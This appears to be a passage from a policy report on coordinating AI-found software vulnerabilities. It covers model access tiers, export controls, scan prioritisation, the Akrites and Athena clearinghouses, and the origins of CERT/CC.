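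An FFRDC can coordinate vulnerability reports, as the Software Engineering Institute does through its long-running CERT/CC. The institute has roughly 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year. But recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up, which is slow when models improve every few months. FAS also acknowledges complaints that sponsors micromanage and that centres drift into work outside their original purpose. Because an FFRDC must open its affairs to its sponsor, anyone who reports an embargoed flaw to it should assume that the sponsoring agency could see it.

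Only governments can give a body the power to compel anyone. FAS wants the White House to examine whether CAISI+ needs legal authority to demand documents or access to models. A private host would depend on developers' consent unless Congress passed a law that gave it that power. Fortune (2026) reported that after Mythos, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, called for a regulator similar to the US Food and Drug Administration and for more international coordination. Such a regulator would oversee developers, and it could require them to supply a model to a host and leave the searches to that host.

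A national body of any kind may struggle to win trust abroad. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body for frontier AI. A Lawfare podcast about the plan discussed why allies might be reluctant to accept an American body with industry funding as an international authority. A treaty body would give other governments a vote, but countries often take years to negotiate and ratify a treaty. They would also have to agree on which members could see unpatched flaws, and some members might want to use those flaws for spying. CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, one of the more developed plans for a large international institution, is about AI research rather than vulnerabilities.

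## Access to the strongest models and the choice of what to scan

A host body, whatever its legal form, can search for flaws only if someone supplies a model that is good at finding them. A few companies own the strongest models, and the versions they sell to the public block most security work. Anthropic explains in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its public safeguards are deliberately conservative because the same abilities help defenders fix a flaw and attackers exploit it. A host therefore needs a company's permission both to use its model and to use it with fewer safeguards.

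The second permission makes a large difference. Anthropic ran its Claude Opus 5.5 model on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The Hacker News reported that the public safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt, and that the safeguards in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers for vetted users still blocked 46. The middle tier's safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. These tasks may not resemble a host's daily work, and the lowest tier does let a host check whether a suspected flaw is real. But a host that wanted to write exploits, which are often the best proof that a flaw is serious, would need the middle tier.

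### How defenders get access

An applicant to Anthropic's programme first applies as an individual or an organisation and proves its identity. It then describes its security work, confirms that its accounts meet certain security standards and sends any further evidence the access tier requires. Anthropic decides whether to approve the application, and the US government takes part in the decision for the highest tier. After approval, an organisation's administrator usually has to turn on access for particular staff.

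OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which the company now also calls Daybreak Access, works similarly but has two tiers, Blue and Red.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it allows | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, including checking suspected flaws | Identity, type of work, basic account security |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | An established testing team or firm, background checks, stricter security |
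| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test such systems, and work that Red Team Access does not permit |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work with fewer refusals, though not on the newest models | Identity, intended use; for individuals, a physical security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Test attacks and exploits, with specialised cyber models | Stronger verification and a separate approval |

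OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion should favour a public-interest host. Even Red does not automatically include the GPT-6 Cyber model, because OpenAI approves customers for it separately. Buying other OpenAI services does not guarantee access either.

Applicants whom Anthropic rejects may reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Neither company's guidance describes an appeal to anyone outside the company. Still, the published tiers are an improvement on the first months of Project Glasswing, because applicants can now at least see what evidence they need. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access behind the scenes.

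A new host would fit these rules awkwardly. To get Red Team Access, a security firm needs a credential in its own name, such as a recent CVE credit or a recognised testing accreditation. A small firm without one must have been registered for at least a year. A newly founded host could probably qualify by starting in the lowest tier, finding a flaw and earning a CVE credit. Anthropic aims to decide on the lowest tier within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand is currently delaying Red Team Access decisions.

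The rules on working for others would affect a host more. Anthropic treats independent research and coordinated disclosure as internal use, which every tier covers, so a host could scan open-source projects on its own initiative. If a bank asked it to search the bank's private code, the host would need a separate approval, and the bank could receive only finished reports that the host's staff had reviewed. OpenAI bars Daybreak users from using it to serve customers and directs companies that want to do so to a partner programme. It also limits Daybreak users to systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. A host could test its own copy of an open-source program but would need a water utility's agreement to test the utility's network.

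To help detect misuse, Anthropic also records what users in its programme do, unless it has exempted them. These records could show Anthropic which projects a host was searching and what the host had found, including flaws in Anthropic's own software.

### What happens when a supplier withdraws

OpenAI reserves a broader right to withdraw access than Anthropic, which ties withdrawal to breaches of its policies. OpenAI may suspend or end access, without a refund, whenever it thinks this is necessary to protect its services "or its business". If it read those words broadly, it could cut off a host that published something embarrassing about it.

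A host could obtain models on four kinds of terms, and each would leave it in a different position if the supplier withdrew access. Donated credits, like those Anthropic has given, are the cheapest. But they work only with the donor's models, and the donor can decline to renew them. The host would then have no claim against anyone and no money for another supplier.

A host that bought access to a model would not depend on a donor for it, and could spend its remaining budget with another provider. If it switched, it would still lose any work it had built around the first model, such as tested instructions and tools. It might also lose money it had already paid, since OpenAI's terms rule out a refund.

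A stronger arrangement would be a multi-year contract that entitled the host to each new model as soon as the developer's own security staff had it. The contract could require months of notice before the supply ended and send disputes to an arbitrator. It would have to cover new models because old ones lose their value quickly. OpenAI, for example, plans to remove the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027. Anthropic's tiers do include new models as they appear, but the company can change the tiers. With a contract, a host could at least sue a supplier that broke it, though the host's scans would stop in the meantime.

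The fourth option is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone can run it. The developer cannot recall copies already downloaded, and the host decides which safeguards apply. But the host has to pay for its own computers and accept a model that is usually weaker than the best restricted ones. The security company Aisle reproduced some of Anthropic's findings with older public models, which suggests that a weaker model would still be useful. The gap may also narrow, since in June Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as strong as Mythos within six to twelve months. If one of them published its weights, a host would have a much better fallback, but attackers could use the model too.

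The first three options share a weakness that became clear on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic and placed its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls. The order covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic responded by cutting off all customers, including American ones. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the sudden loss frustrated security and technology companies. Access later returned in phases. Baran, writing in Cyber Security News, reported that defenders in energy, healthcare, finance and telecommunications had regained Mythos 5 while Anthropic was still negotiating over others.

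A better contract would not have prevented this, because a company cannot keep a promise that the government has forbidden it to keep. A second supplier such as OpenAI would have helped, since the order named only Anthropic's models, but it would help less against a broader order because OpenAI is also American. Two days later, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said, "It is never a good idea to have one option" (quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). The safest arrangement for a host would be to have contracts with at least two developers, as well as an open-weight model that its staff had already tested on real projects.

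### Governments and companies that asked from abroad

The June order interrupted a dispute that had begun soon after Mythos Preview appeared. In April Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations to the programme, which would have more than doubled it, and the White House objected, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). Some of the new users would have been in Japan. According to Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access*, which relays a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, officials objected because they were concerned about security and reportedly worried that more users would leave too little computing power for the US government's own use of the model.

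European institutions pressed hardest for access. Schaefer's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026) reported that in mid-May European banks, software companies and governments still could not test their defences against the model. At the end of the month, officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive, travelled to San Francisco to ask for access. Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) had announced the visit. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic held that Washington had to approve any transfer of access to a foreign government.

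On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Glasswing to include some foreign applicants and said it would expand it further. Ten days later, the export order reversed much of this. The Next Web (2026) reported on 25 June that the EU had then taken its case to the White House instead of to Anthropic. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the White House was still restricting European access in early July, although the EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supply chains for AI. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls instead of having them imposed.

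Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, was able to test both Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra. It had a specific service to offer developers, which may be a better basis for access than a general request on behalf of a country's banks.

Anthropic's October programme appears to allow foreign applicants. It accepts national identity cards and recognises accreditations including CHECK, a British government scheme for security testers. But the US government takes part in reviewing Specialized Access, the highest tier, so it has a direct say over who enters, and an export order could still close the other tiers to foreign applicants.

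These events affect where a host should be based and whom it could employ. A host in Geneva or Singapore would have lost access to Mythos 5 in June. A host in the United States would also have had difficulty if it employed foreign nationals, because the order applied to foreign nationals inside the country, including those working for Anthropic. An international body could reduce this risk by agreeing terms with the US government in advance, but it would then depend on that government as well as on the developer.

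### Choosing what to scan

A host with a working model would still have far too few people to check the results from all the code it could search. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by May and had reported flaws to 680 projects by November. For Glasswing's June expansion, it looked for organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

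A host could make its decisions easier to check by publishing a simple rule for choosing what to scan. One such rule scores how widely people use the software and how much harm a serious flaw in it could do, each from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two scores by the estimated chance that someone will fix what the scan finds. Three invented projects show how it works.

| Invented project | Use | Harm | Chance of a fix | Score |
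|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image library in most phones, kept up by one overworked volunteer | 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Messaging server for hospitals, with a small paid team | 3 | 5 | 0.8 | 12.0 |
| Level editor for a computer game, with keen volunteers | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The hospital server comes first, although far more people use the image library. The library's volunteer would probably fix few of the flaws, and the host would then have a secret list of ways to attack most of the world's phones. The game editor comes last, however quickly its volunteers would fix a flaw, because a flaw there would do little harm.

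A host that only followed this ranking would keep avoiding the neglected projects that most need help. Attackers can scan the image library too, and they benefit if its volunteer maintainer has no time to fix it. The chance of a fix is the only number in the table that a host can easily change. If the host paid an engineer to work with the maintainer and the chance rose to 0.7, the library would score 14 and move to the top. The rule is therefore as useful for deciding where to fund repairs as for deciding what to scan.

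The scores are crude because a scale of 1 to 5 hides the difference between a million users and a billion, and nobody knows how bad a project's flaws are before looking for them. A host should use the rule for a first sort and let people overrule it if they publish their reasons. Outsiders could then see whether software that mattered to the host's funders kept moving up the list.

Anthropic already considers similar factors. According to its notes on the public ledger, it contacts maintainers based on how severe the findings are and how many reports the maintainers already have. For its opt-in service, Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* borrows the criteria of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free testing service for open-source code. The main ones are whether remote attackers can reach the software and how many people and other projects depend on it. Anthropic also looks at a project's age, how often it is updated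 and a published "criticality score", but it makes an overall judgement instead of applying a formula.

### Scanning with and without consent

Open-source licences let anyone read and study the code, so a host would not usually need permission to scan it. In most of Anthropic's open-source scanning, the company chooses the project, and the maintainers may first learn of the scan when a report arrives. Scanning without permission lets a finder search the most important software without waiting for a reply, but it also gives maintainers work they didn't ask for and a deadline, normally 90 days.

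OSS Scanner instead has a project's core maintainers apply through GitHub, and Anthropic considers each application individually. It scans accepted projects for free and emails the maintainers reports, each explaining a suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and, where possible, how to fix it. Later scans look for new flaws and ones that earlier scans missed. The maintainers can specify what to test, which inputs an attacker might control, how to rate severity and what kind of patch would help, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*.

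In return for accepting unreviewed findings, maintainers face no fixed disclosure deadline, though a 90-day period may begin if Anthropic later confirms a finding through its ordinary process. In an early test, professional testers examined 97 findings, from 48 projects, that the scanner had rated high or critical. They judged 85 ready for disclosure. Another 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's reports, including the unreviewed ones, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. cURL had a much worse experience with low-severity findings, so a host that copied the service might do well to send only serious findings by default.

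Maintainers can pause or leave OSS Scanner, which stops the unreviewed reports and returns them to receiving reviewed ones under Anthropic's standard process. They cannot stop Anthropic from scanning their code. This is defensible because attackers also scan code without asking permission.

An opt-in service also tends to miss the projects most at risk. Anthropic says OSS Scanner suits teams that can already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws. The lone volunteer behind the hypothetical image library would be wise not to join, and an abandoned project has nobody to apply. A host could offer opt-in scans to well-staffed projects and scan a short list of critical projects without asking, as long as it reviewed those findings itself and offered help with repairs.

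### Letting an outside panel decide

Scientists have long shared instruments that too many people want to use. Astronomers anywhere in the world can apply for time on the Hubble Space Telescope. Panels of outside astronomers rank the proposals, and since 2018 they have done so without seeing the applicants' names. The director of the institute that runs the telescope's science programme makes the final awards and holds some time back for unexpected events, such as an exploding star. The US Department of Energy gives out up to 60% of the time on its largest supercomputers through a yearly competition called INCITE. Outside experts judge the science, and staff at the computing centres check that the applicant's software can use the machine well.

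A host could borrow much of this. Maintainers and researchers would propose projects to scan, an outside panel would rank them by published criteria, and members would leave the room when the panel discussed their own employer's software. The director would keep a reserve for emergencies. The panel, rather than the developer, would then choose the targets, and funders could not easily influence its choices.

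The comparison is weakest on ownership, because institutions that run a telescope or a supercomputer control it and can promise time on it a year ahead. A host's panel could allocate only the access a developer had agreed to supply, and the June order would have cancelled its awards overnight. A yearly competition would also be far too slow for models that improve every few months.

A bad decision could also do more harm than in astronomy, where choosing a weak proposal wastes a few nights of telescope time. A panel that gave the wrong applicant a model with few safeguards could help an attacker. It would therefore need to know exactly who was applying, so it could not copy Hubble's anonymous review. It could avoid much of this danger by awarding scans run by the host's own staff instead of access to the model.

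A model can also serve more users at once than a telescope can. Hubble can point at only one part of the sky at a time, but a developer with enough computers can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Computing power does run short, as the White House reportedly feared, but Anthropic limits access mainly to prevent misuse. It expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools, and no panel could read that many proposals. It is harder to increase the number of people who can check findings and write patches, so a panel might do more good by allocating their time than by allocating time on the model.

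## How industry-run bodies process findings: Akrites and Athena

In June 2026 two industry coalitions took on the work of checking findings from scans, preparing fixes and getting them to users. The Linux Foundation runs Akrites, and Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, runs Athena. Members and other outsiders supply most of the findings, so both coalitions depend less on a developer's permission than a host that ran all its own scans would.

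Akrites is close to the joint office that AI developers could own together without giving up control of the work. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced it on 25 June with 19 signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM, two banks, two telecoms companies and several security vendors. Christopher Robinson, its chief technology officer, said its sole mission is to coordinate AI-enabled reports with upstream maintainers so that everyone gets the fixes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. On that description, Akrites could take over the later stages of Anthropic's open-source work, but Anthropic would still choose what to scan.

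Members pay a fee set by their membership tier (Associate, General or Premier), and each must contribute between one and ten engineers. With just over 20 founding members, that comes to roughly 20 to 200 engineers. Twenty would be very few for an organisation that had received thousands of reports by August. Alpha-Omega, the Linux Foundation's fund for open-source security, is providing seed money, but the foundation did not announce the amount.

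### A report's path through Akrites

Reports to Akrites are meant to enter through a platform based on VINCE, which the coordinator CERT/CC developed in 2020 for managing vulnerability reports. A shared response team then takes charge of each report, so that maintainers deal with one group instead of many strangers. Akrites also uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how far recipients may share information.

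The team first has to work out whether it already has a report of the same flaw. This can be hard because one person may send a crash and another a written argument about a missing length check, even though both reports concern the same faulty line. Akrites is adding language models to VINCE to recognise such pairs. A wrong match can do more harm than a missed one, since the team might close a report about a different flaw in the same function. The team can check a match by applying the patch for one report and rerunning the reproduction from the other. If the attack still works, the reports describe different flaws or the patch is incomplete.

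Robinson estimated that 30% of the reports Akrites had received by August were duplicates. Removing them would help maintainers less than the founders' complaints about duplicates suggest. If 30% of the 70 or so messages OpenSSL's team was receiving each month were duplicates, removing them would leave about 49, still more than five times as many as it used to get. Most of the reduction in maintainers' work would have to come from rejecting false reports and sending good patches with the real ones.

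Akrites has explained less about how it validates reports. Pat Opet, head of security at JPMorganChase, which co-founded Akrites, said that maintainers should receive confirmed vulnerabilities with well-tested fixes. Akrites lists several standard tools for ranking vulnerabilities, including CVSS, which scores severity, and EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon. EPSS scores only published CVEs, so it can't help rank flaws that are still secret, and the team will have to judge many of the most sensitive cases itself.

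Next, the team works with the maintainers on a fix. Akrites also plans to use language models to draft patches, but it promises that fixes will go into the original project "on maintainers' terms". An active maintainer can therefore reject a patch, ask for another or take months to reply.

Akrites also wants to help critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, before attackers can use a flaw. This help is most clearly needed when a patch comes out, because attackers can study the change and work out what it repaired. Chainguard reported in *Summer of Clearinghouses* that, in its own experiments, an advisory became a working exploit in under an hour. Akrites' founders did not explain which operators would qualify for early help or what they would receive. Their open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, also warned that each extra party holding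 an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely, so a broad definition of critical infrastructure would work against their first priority.

The last step is publication, usually with a CVE number and a machine-readable statement of which products the flaw affects. The founders said they would measure success by how many systems install the patch instead of how many patches come out. This is the right measure, but Akrites has little control over it, because it can give vendors and operators warning and instructions but can't make them act. On 21 October the PHP project, whose language runs roughly 70% of websites with a known server-side language, released fixes for two critical flaws. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that details of both had leaked the day before. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argues that even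 a well-coordinated release is only a milestone, since the fix still has to reach running systems.

### What Akrites has done so far

In August Akrites had only a first draft of its tools. Robinson expected the platform to go live and begin taking automated reports in September. Before that, specialists from the member companies were to audit it, try to break into it, and then run a mix of real and invented data through it. Akrites plans to publish the finished software for anyone to use, which could save a future host body months of work.

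Akrites does not appear to have published any results since then. There is no public count of the flaws it has confirmed, passed to maintainers or helped to fix, and it is unclear whether the platform opened on time. The best outside evidence, from founding member Chainguard, suggests a delay. In July, Chainguard expected a first wave of coordinated fixes through Akrites to start that month. Chainguard's page about Athena, which lists updates as late as November, still describes Akrites as "spinning up" its response team, although that wording may be out of date.

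Akrites could publish the number of flaws it has helped to patch without giving attackers much help, even though a body that handles secret flaws will always have some work it can't describe. Anthropic publishes such a count for its own scanning. Until Akrites does the same, it mainly shows that competitors can agree on a process, and it is too early to tell whether the process works.

### The maintainer of last resort

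Some important packages have nobody to receive a report. For these, Akrites has promised to act as "maintainer of last resort", which means that its own people would prepare and release the fix. Chainguard, which is helping to set up this function, wrote in *Expanding Athena* that Akrites would look after the package, fix the current version and handle further reports until a real maintainer returned.

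The promise caused an argument on oss-security, a public mailing list where people discuss flaws in open-source software. On 31 July, in a discussion about how the GNOME desktop project tracks security problems, Eli Schwartz wrote that he had heard Akrites would step in if a project did not fix its software "fast enough". He feared that the Linux Foundation "will fork your project and declare themselves the new maintainers", meaning that it would develop a separate copy of the project. He thought that large technology companies should instead have paid the volunteers whose work they had used for 20 years. Perez (2026), who had missed this part of the plan, quoted the message in his reply and asked where Akrites had announced it.

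David Wheeler (2026) replied on 3 August that Schwartz had misunderstood. He quoted the launch announcement, which limits the role to a critical package that "has no active maintainer". Wheeler disclosed that he worked for the Linux Foundation, though not on Akrites, and said he was not speaking for the project.

Emily Shepherd (2026) objected that an abandoned project keeps its copyright and its licence. She gave the example of pkgconfig, a tool that programmers use when building software, whose licence lets anyone make a fork but forbids them to release it under the project's name. If Akrites declared itself the maintainer of such a project, it would still be bound by the licence, however good its intentions.

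Wheeler was right about what Akrites had announced, and nothing in the announcement supports a forced takeover of a project that someone is running. The last-resort role does not apply when a maintainer is present but refuses certain reports, which seems to be the situation Schwartz had in mind. But neither the announcement nor the open letter defines "active", so it is unclear whether a volunteer who answers email twice a year would count. The question may come up often, because Chainguard estimates that coordinated disclosure might reach half of the projects at best and that "the rest need a backstop". Many of the maintainers it had in mind have not left but are burned out or overwhelmed by poor reports.

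Shepherd's objection has a practical side too. Akrites could usually avoid the legal problem by giving its fork a new name, but developers' tools normally download a package by name, so the fix would reach only people who switched to the fork. Those who had forgotten they used the package would stay exposed. To reach them, Akrites would have to get control of the original name from the package's owner or the service that distributes it.

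Some of these services already have rules that Akrites could copy. The Python Package Index, which distributes most Python libraries, treats a project as abandoned only if its owner can't be reached, has made no release for a year and shows no activity on the project's home page. Its staff try to contact the owner at least three times over up to six weeks. Someone who wants to take over the name must also explain why a fork under a different name would not be enough. Six weeks is a long time to leave a serious flaw unpatched, so Akrites might need a faster rule for emergencies, with a promise to return the project if the owner came back.

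### How Athena works

Chainguard began building Athena quietly because customers asked for help with flaws that AI models found in code the customers did not own. A bank that tests its own application with a strong model often finds an exploit that runs through an open-source library several layers down in its dependencies, which the bank has no authority to fix. Chainguard (2026) announced the coalition on 15 June with ten other companies, including the banks BNY and JPMorganChase and the network companies Cisco and Cloudflare. More than two dozen organisations now take part.

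A member submits a finding through an encrypted portal, anonymously if it wishes. Chainguard removes duplicates, traces when the flaw entered the code and checks whether the newest version already contains a fix. It then builds a "hardened" copy of the library, with the flaw repaired. Members can install these private builds for 30 days before disclosure, according to Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks*.

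Meanwhile, security and network companies receive details that help them block attacks. A firm that filters web traffic, for instance, can stop requests that would trigger the flaw, which protects a small hospital that would not have installed a patch in time. Each firm first describes which software and kinds of flaw it can help with, and how much notice it needs. Chainguard's staff review this description, and a filter then sends the firm only matching vulnerabilities. The firm accepts or declines each one, so Chainguard can learn which warnings the firm can use.

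If the newest version of the library has the flaw, Athena passes the fix to Akrites, which is to take it to the maintainers. Chainguard handles disclosure itself if only older versions are vulnerable. Flaws found only in older versions are common, because companies often run old versions and the models test what is installed. The maintainers may have repaired the flaw years ago without realizing it was a security problem. Such a "silent fix" usually has no CVE, so scanning tools do not warn anyone who still uses the old version. Upstream projects usually won't patch old versions, since they advise users to upgrade.

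Athena's most distinctive contribution is probably its work on silent fixes, whereas Akrites has promised fixes to current versions. A host body that dealt only with upstream maintainers would miss many of the vulnerable systems in use.

### What Athena's numbers show

SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) reported in late June that Athena had processed over 20,000 findings and produced more than 2,000 patches across 500 projects. On 7 July Chainguard reported more than 40,000 findings, 42% of them of high or critical severity. It gave the share in packages more than five years old as about 7%, but as 11% later in the same post.

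In mid-September Chainguard still reported more than 40,000 findings and more than 2,000 patches, in an article that The Hacker News republished in November as *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). The totals are rounded and may hide some progress. One patch can also repair several flaws, so the share of findings still open could be below 95%. But the published count of findings doubled over the summer while that of patches did not change.

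In July, Chainguard had argued that a clearinghouse is safe only if findings pass through it quickly, since any finding waiting under embargo could leak. "If our pool is growing, we're failing," it wrote. In September, it said it had been holding back a large number of findings because disclosing them responsibly was much harder than writing the fixes. By Chainguard's own standard, Athena was failing at that point.

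Disclosure began on 28 September with about 50 flaws, all of which had been fixed silently. Chainguard chose low-risk cases to find out what would go wrong before it released thousands more. When a project does not accept fixes to old versions, Chainguard publishes a patch file under the project's original licence, along with an advisory that scanning tools can read. It stresses that it is not forking these projects or claiming to maintain them. The more dangerous findings, including those that let an attacker run code without logging in, go through Akrites under embargo.

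Athena's page now lists 21,175 "validated zero days". Even if disclosures rose to 1,000 a month, disclosing them all would take about 21 months, not counting any new ones. The most urgent flaws also depend on Akrites, and outsiders can't measure how fast it works.

### Chainguard's conflict of interest

Athena delivers its hardened builds through Chainguard Libraries, a collection of repaired libraries that Chainguard sells access to. Suppose Chainguard plans to disclose a flaw on 1 December. Athena's members can install the repaired version from early November, and all Chainguard Libraries customers get the patch on disclosure day. Users of the original project have to wait for its maintainers to release a fix, which may take longer, or apply a patch file by hand if Chainguard has published one.

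Chainguard's subscriptions are worth more when upstream fixes are slow. The company could gain from giving priority to libraries its customers use, or from putting less effort into the difficult job of getting maintainers to accept patches. These incentives matter even if Chainguard never delays a fix on purpose, because paying customers will complain about late builds, while most users of a volunteer's project won't know there is anything to complain about. Chainguard has also joined Glasswing and now searches for flaws itself, confirming more than a dozen in a single project during one six-hour run with Mythos. It therefore finds flaws, decides what happens to other people's findings and sells the repaired software.

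RapidFort, a Chainguard competitor that sells its own security products, raised a similar concern when it joined Akrites. Its chief executive, Mehran Farimani, warned against splitting up open source "behind proprietary walls", though he did not name Chainguard.

Chainguard's main answer is that the final stage should happen "somewhere neutral", which it says is why it helps fund Akrites and gives it fixes for current versions. It also argues that members can leave easily, because a company that stops sending findings to Athena can send new ones elsewhere, and its old ones will no longer be secret after one disclosure period. The blocks installed by network companies also protect people who have never bought anything from Chainguard.

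These answers deal with part of the problem. Akrites can keep Chainguard from controlling the permanent fix, but Chainguard still decides when to hand a finding over, and its members have the repaired version in the meantime. Freedom to leave protects the companies that submit findings but does little for a project's other users, who never chose Athena and can't switch to a rival.

In July, Chainguard urged people to ask any clearinghouse how long a fix typically takes, how often the process needs no human work and how many fixes reach the original project. It promised to publish its own answers, even if they were unflattering, and dismissed counts of findings as vanity. Athena's page features none of these figures, and its headline number is the count of validated zero-days.

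The share of fixes that reach the original project would be the most useful of the promised figures, because it would show how far Athena helps people who are not its customers. The starting point is low. Chainguard reported in July that about 6% of the findings from one major programme, which it did not name, had reached the original projects.

| | Akrites | Athena |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | Linux Foundation, a nonprofit | Chainguard, a company |
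| Main product | Fixes in the original project | Hardened builds, then patches and advisories |
| Help before disclosure | Planned for critical infrastructure | Private builds for members; attack blocking by partners |
| Reports received | Thousands by August, about 30% of them duplicates | More than 40,000 by July |
| Known results | No published count | More than 2,000 patches; about 50 flaws in the first round of disclosures |

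### Too many coordinators?

Besides Akrites and Athena, Poireault lists three other industry initiatives. IBM and Red Hat launched Project Lightwell in May to repair the open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers depend on. In June the Fintech Open Source Foundation, a Linux Foundation forum for the financial sector, set up the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA). NVIDIA introduced the Open Secure AI Alliance in July, and the Linux Foundation is now taking it over, according to Techzine.

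Having several coordinators could easily recreate the duplication that Akrites was meant to end. If two researchers find the same flaw and report it to different coordinators, neither coordinator will notice the duplicate, because both keep their reports secret. If researchers chose at random among five coordinators, two reports of the same flaw would reach the same coordinator only one time in five. The other four times, the maintainers could receive both.

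Lightwell mainly serves Red Hat's customers. Athena passes its fixes for current versions to Akrites, so the two bodies' reports should be combined before they reach a maintainer. Chainguard, Cisco and JPMorganChase helped to found both Athena and Akrites, and IBM and Red Hat belong to Akrites. Once the Open Secure AI Alliance has moved, the Linux Foundation will have three of the five bodies under it. Maintainers might then hear from one coordinator most of the time, if the other bodies keep sending their findings through it.

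The value of a single coordinator also depends on how often finders discover the same flaws, and the evidence conflicts. Chainguard claims that findings "barely overlap", even though they come from the same few dozen popular libraries. Robinson's estimate of 30% and Torvalds' complaint about the Linux security list suggest considerable overlap. Both could be right, because Athena's members test their own applications, which contain a varied mix of old versions, while people who report to maintainers tend to scan the latest code with similar tools. Chainguard also has a reason to play down duplicates, since it presents itself as a company that makes fixes.

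Even without duplicates, separate coordinators can interfere with each other. One might publish a fix for a library while another is still preparing fixes for related flaws in the same code, and attackers who study the first patch could then find the rest. Each pair of coordinators needs some agreement about timing, so three coordinators need three agreements, five need ten and 20 would need 190. Chainguard therefore argues for "a few large ones". It rejects a single coordinator because one pool containing everyone's secret exploits would be too dangerous, and because no country would send flaws in its own infrastructure through another country's pool. Chainguard already runs a large clearinghouse and would be expected to favour this outcome, but both of its reasons are good.

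The coordinators could reduce the remaining overlap without merging. Each could turn the project, file and function involved in a finding into a coded fingerprint and compare it with the others' fingerprints. If two coordinators found a match, they could discuss it without revealing the rest of their findings. Ordinary hashes like those in Anthropic's ledger would not be enough, because two descriptions of one flaw produce different hashes, and anyone could guess a short entry such as a file name and test it. The coordinators would need private set intersection, a family of cryptographic methods that let two parties find the items they share without showing each other their lists. The coordinators would still have to agree on how to label a flaw that involves several files, and they might find it easiest to trust a small independent body with the comparison.

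## Government-run and government-funded coordinators: Gold Eagle and CERT/CC

Governments were coordinating vulnerability reports long before Akrites and Athena existed. The best-known coordinator in the United States is CERT/CC, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that has operated since 1988, mostly on federal money. In July 2026 the government launched its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which relies on CERT/CC's software and analysts. Neither can force a finder to report a flaw or a company to fix one, so both depend on voluntary cooperation.

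### How CERT/CC began

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread between computers through weaknesses in Unix software. It infected perhaps 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere soon worked out how to stop it, but they had no agreed way to tell everyone else. Some sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, so they couldn't receive the instructions.

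Within weeks DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, was paying for a permanent team to act as a contact point. It placed the team at the Software Engineering Institute, the federally funded research centre that Carnegie Mellon runs for the department. According to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), the team's original charter was to help experts communicate, be a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities, carry out research, and serve as a model for other response teams.

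CERT/CC lost the goodwill of many researchers in its early years. It usually waited for the vendor's patch before publishing anything, which let a slow vendor keep a flaw secret indefinitely. Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993, gave frustrated researchers a place to publish full details of flaws. In October 2000 CERT/CC adopted a default deadline of 45 days from the first report, after which it would publish whether or not a patch existed. It can publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. The default is half the 90 days that Anthropic and many other finders allow.

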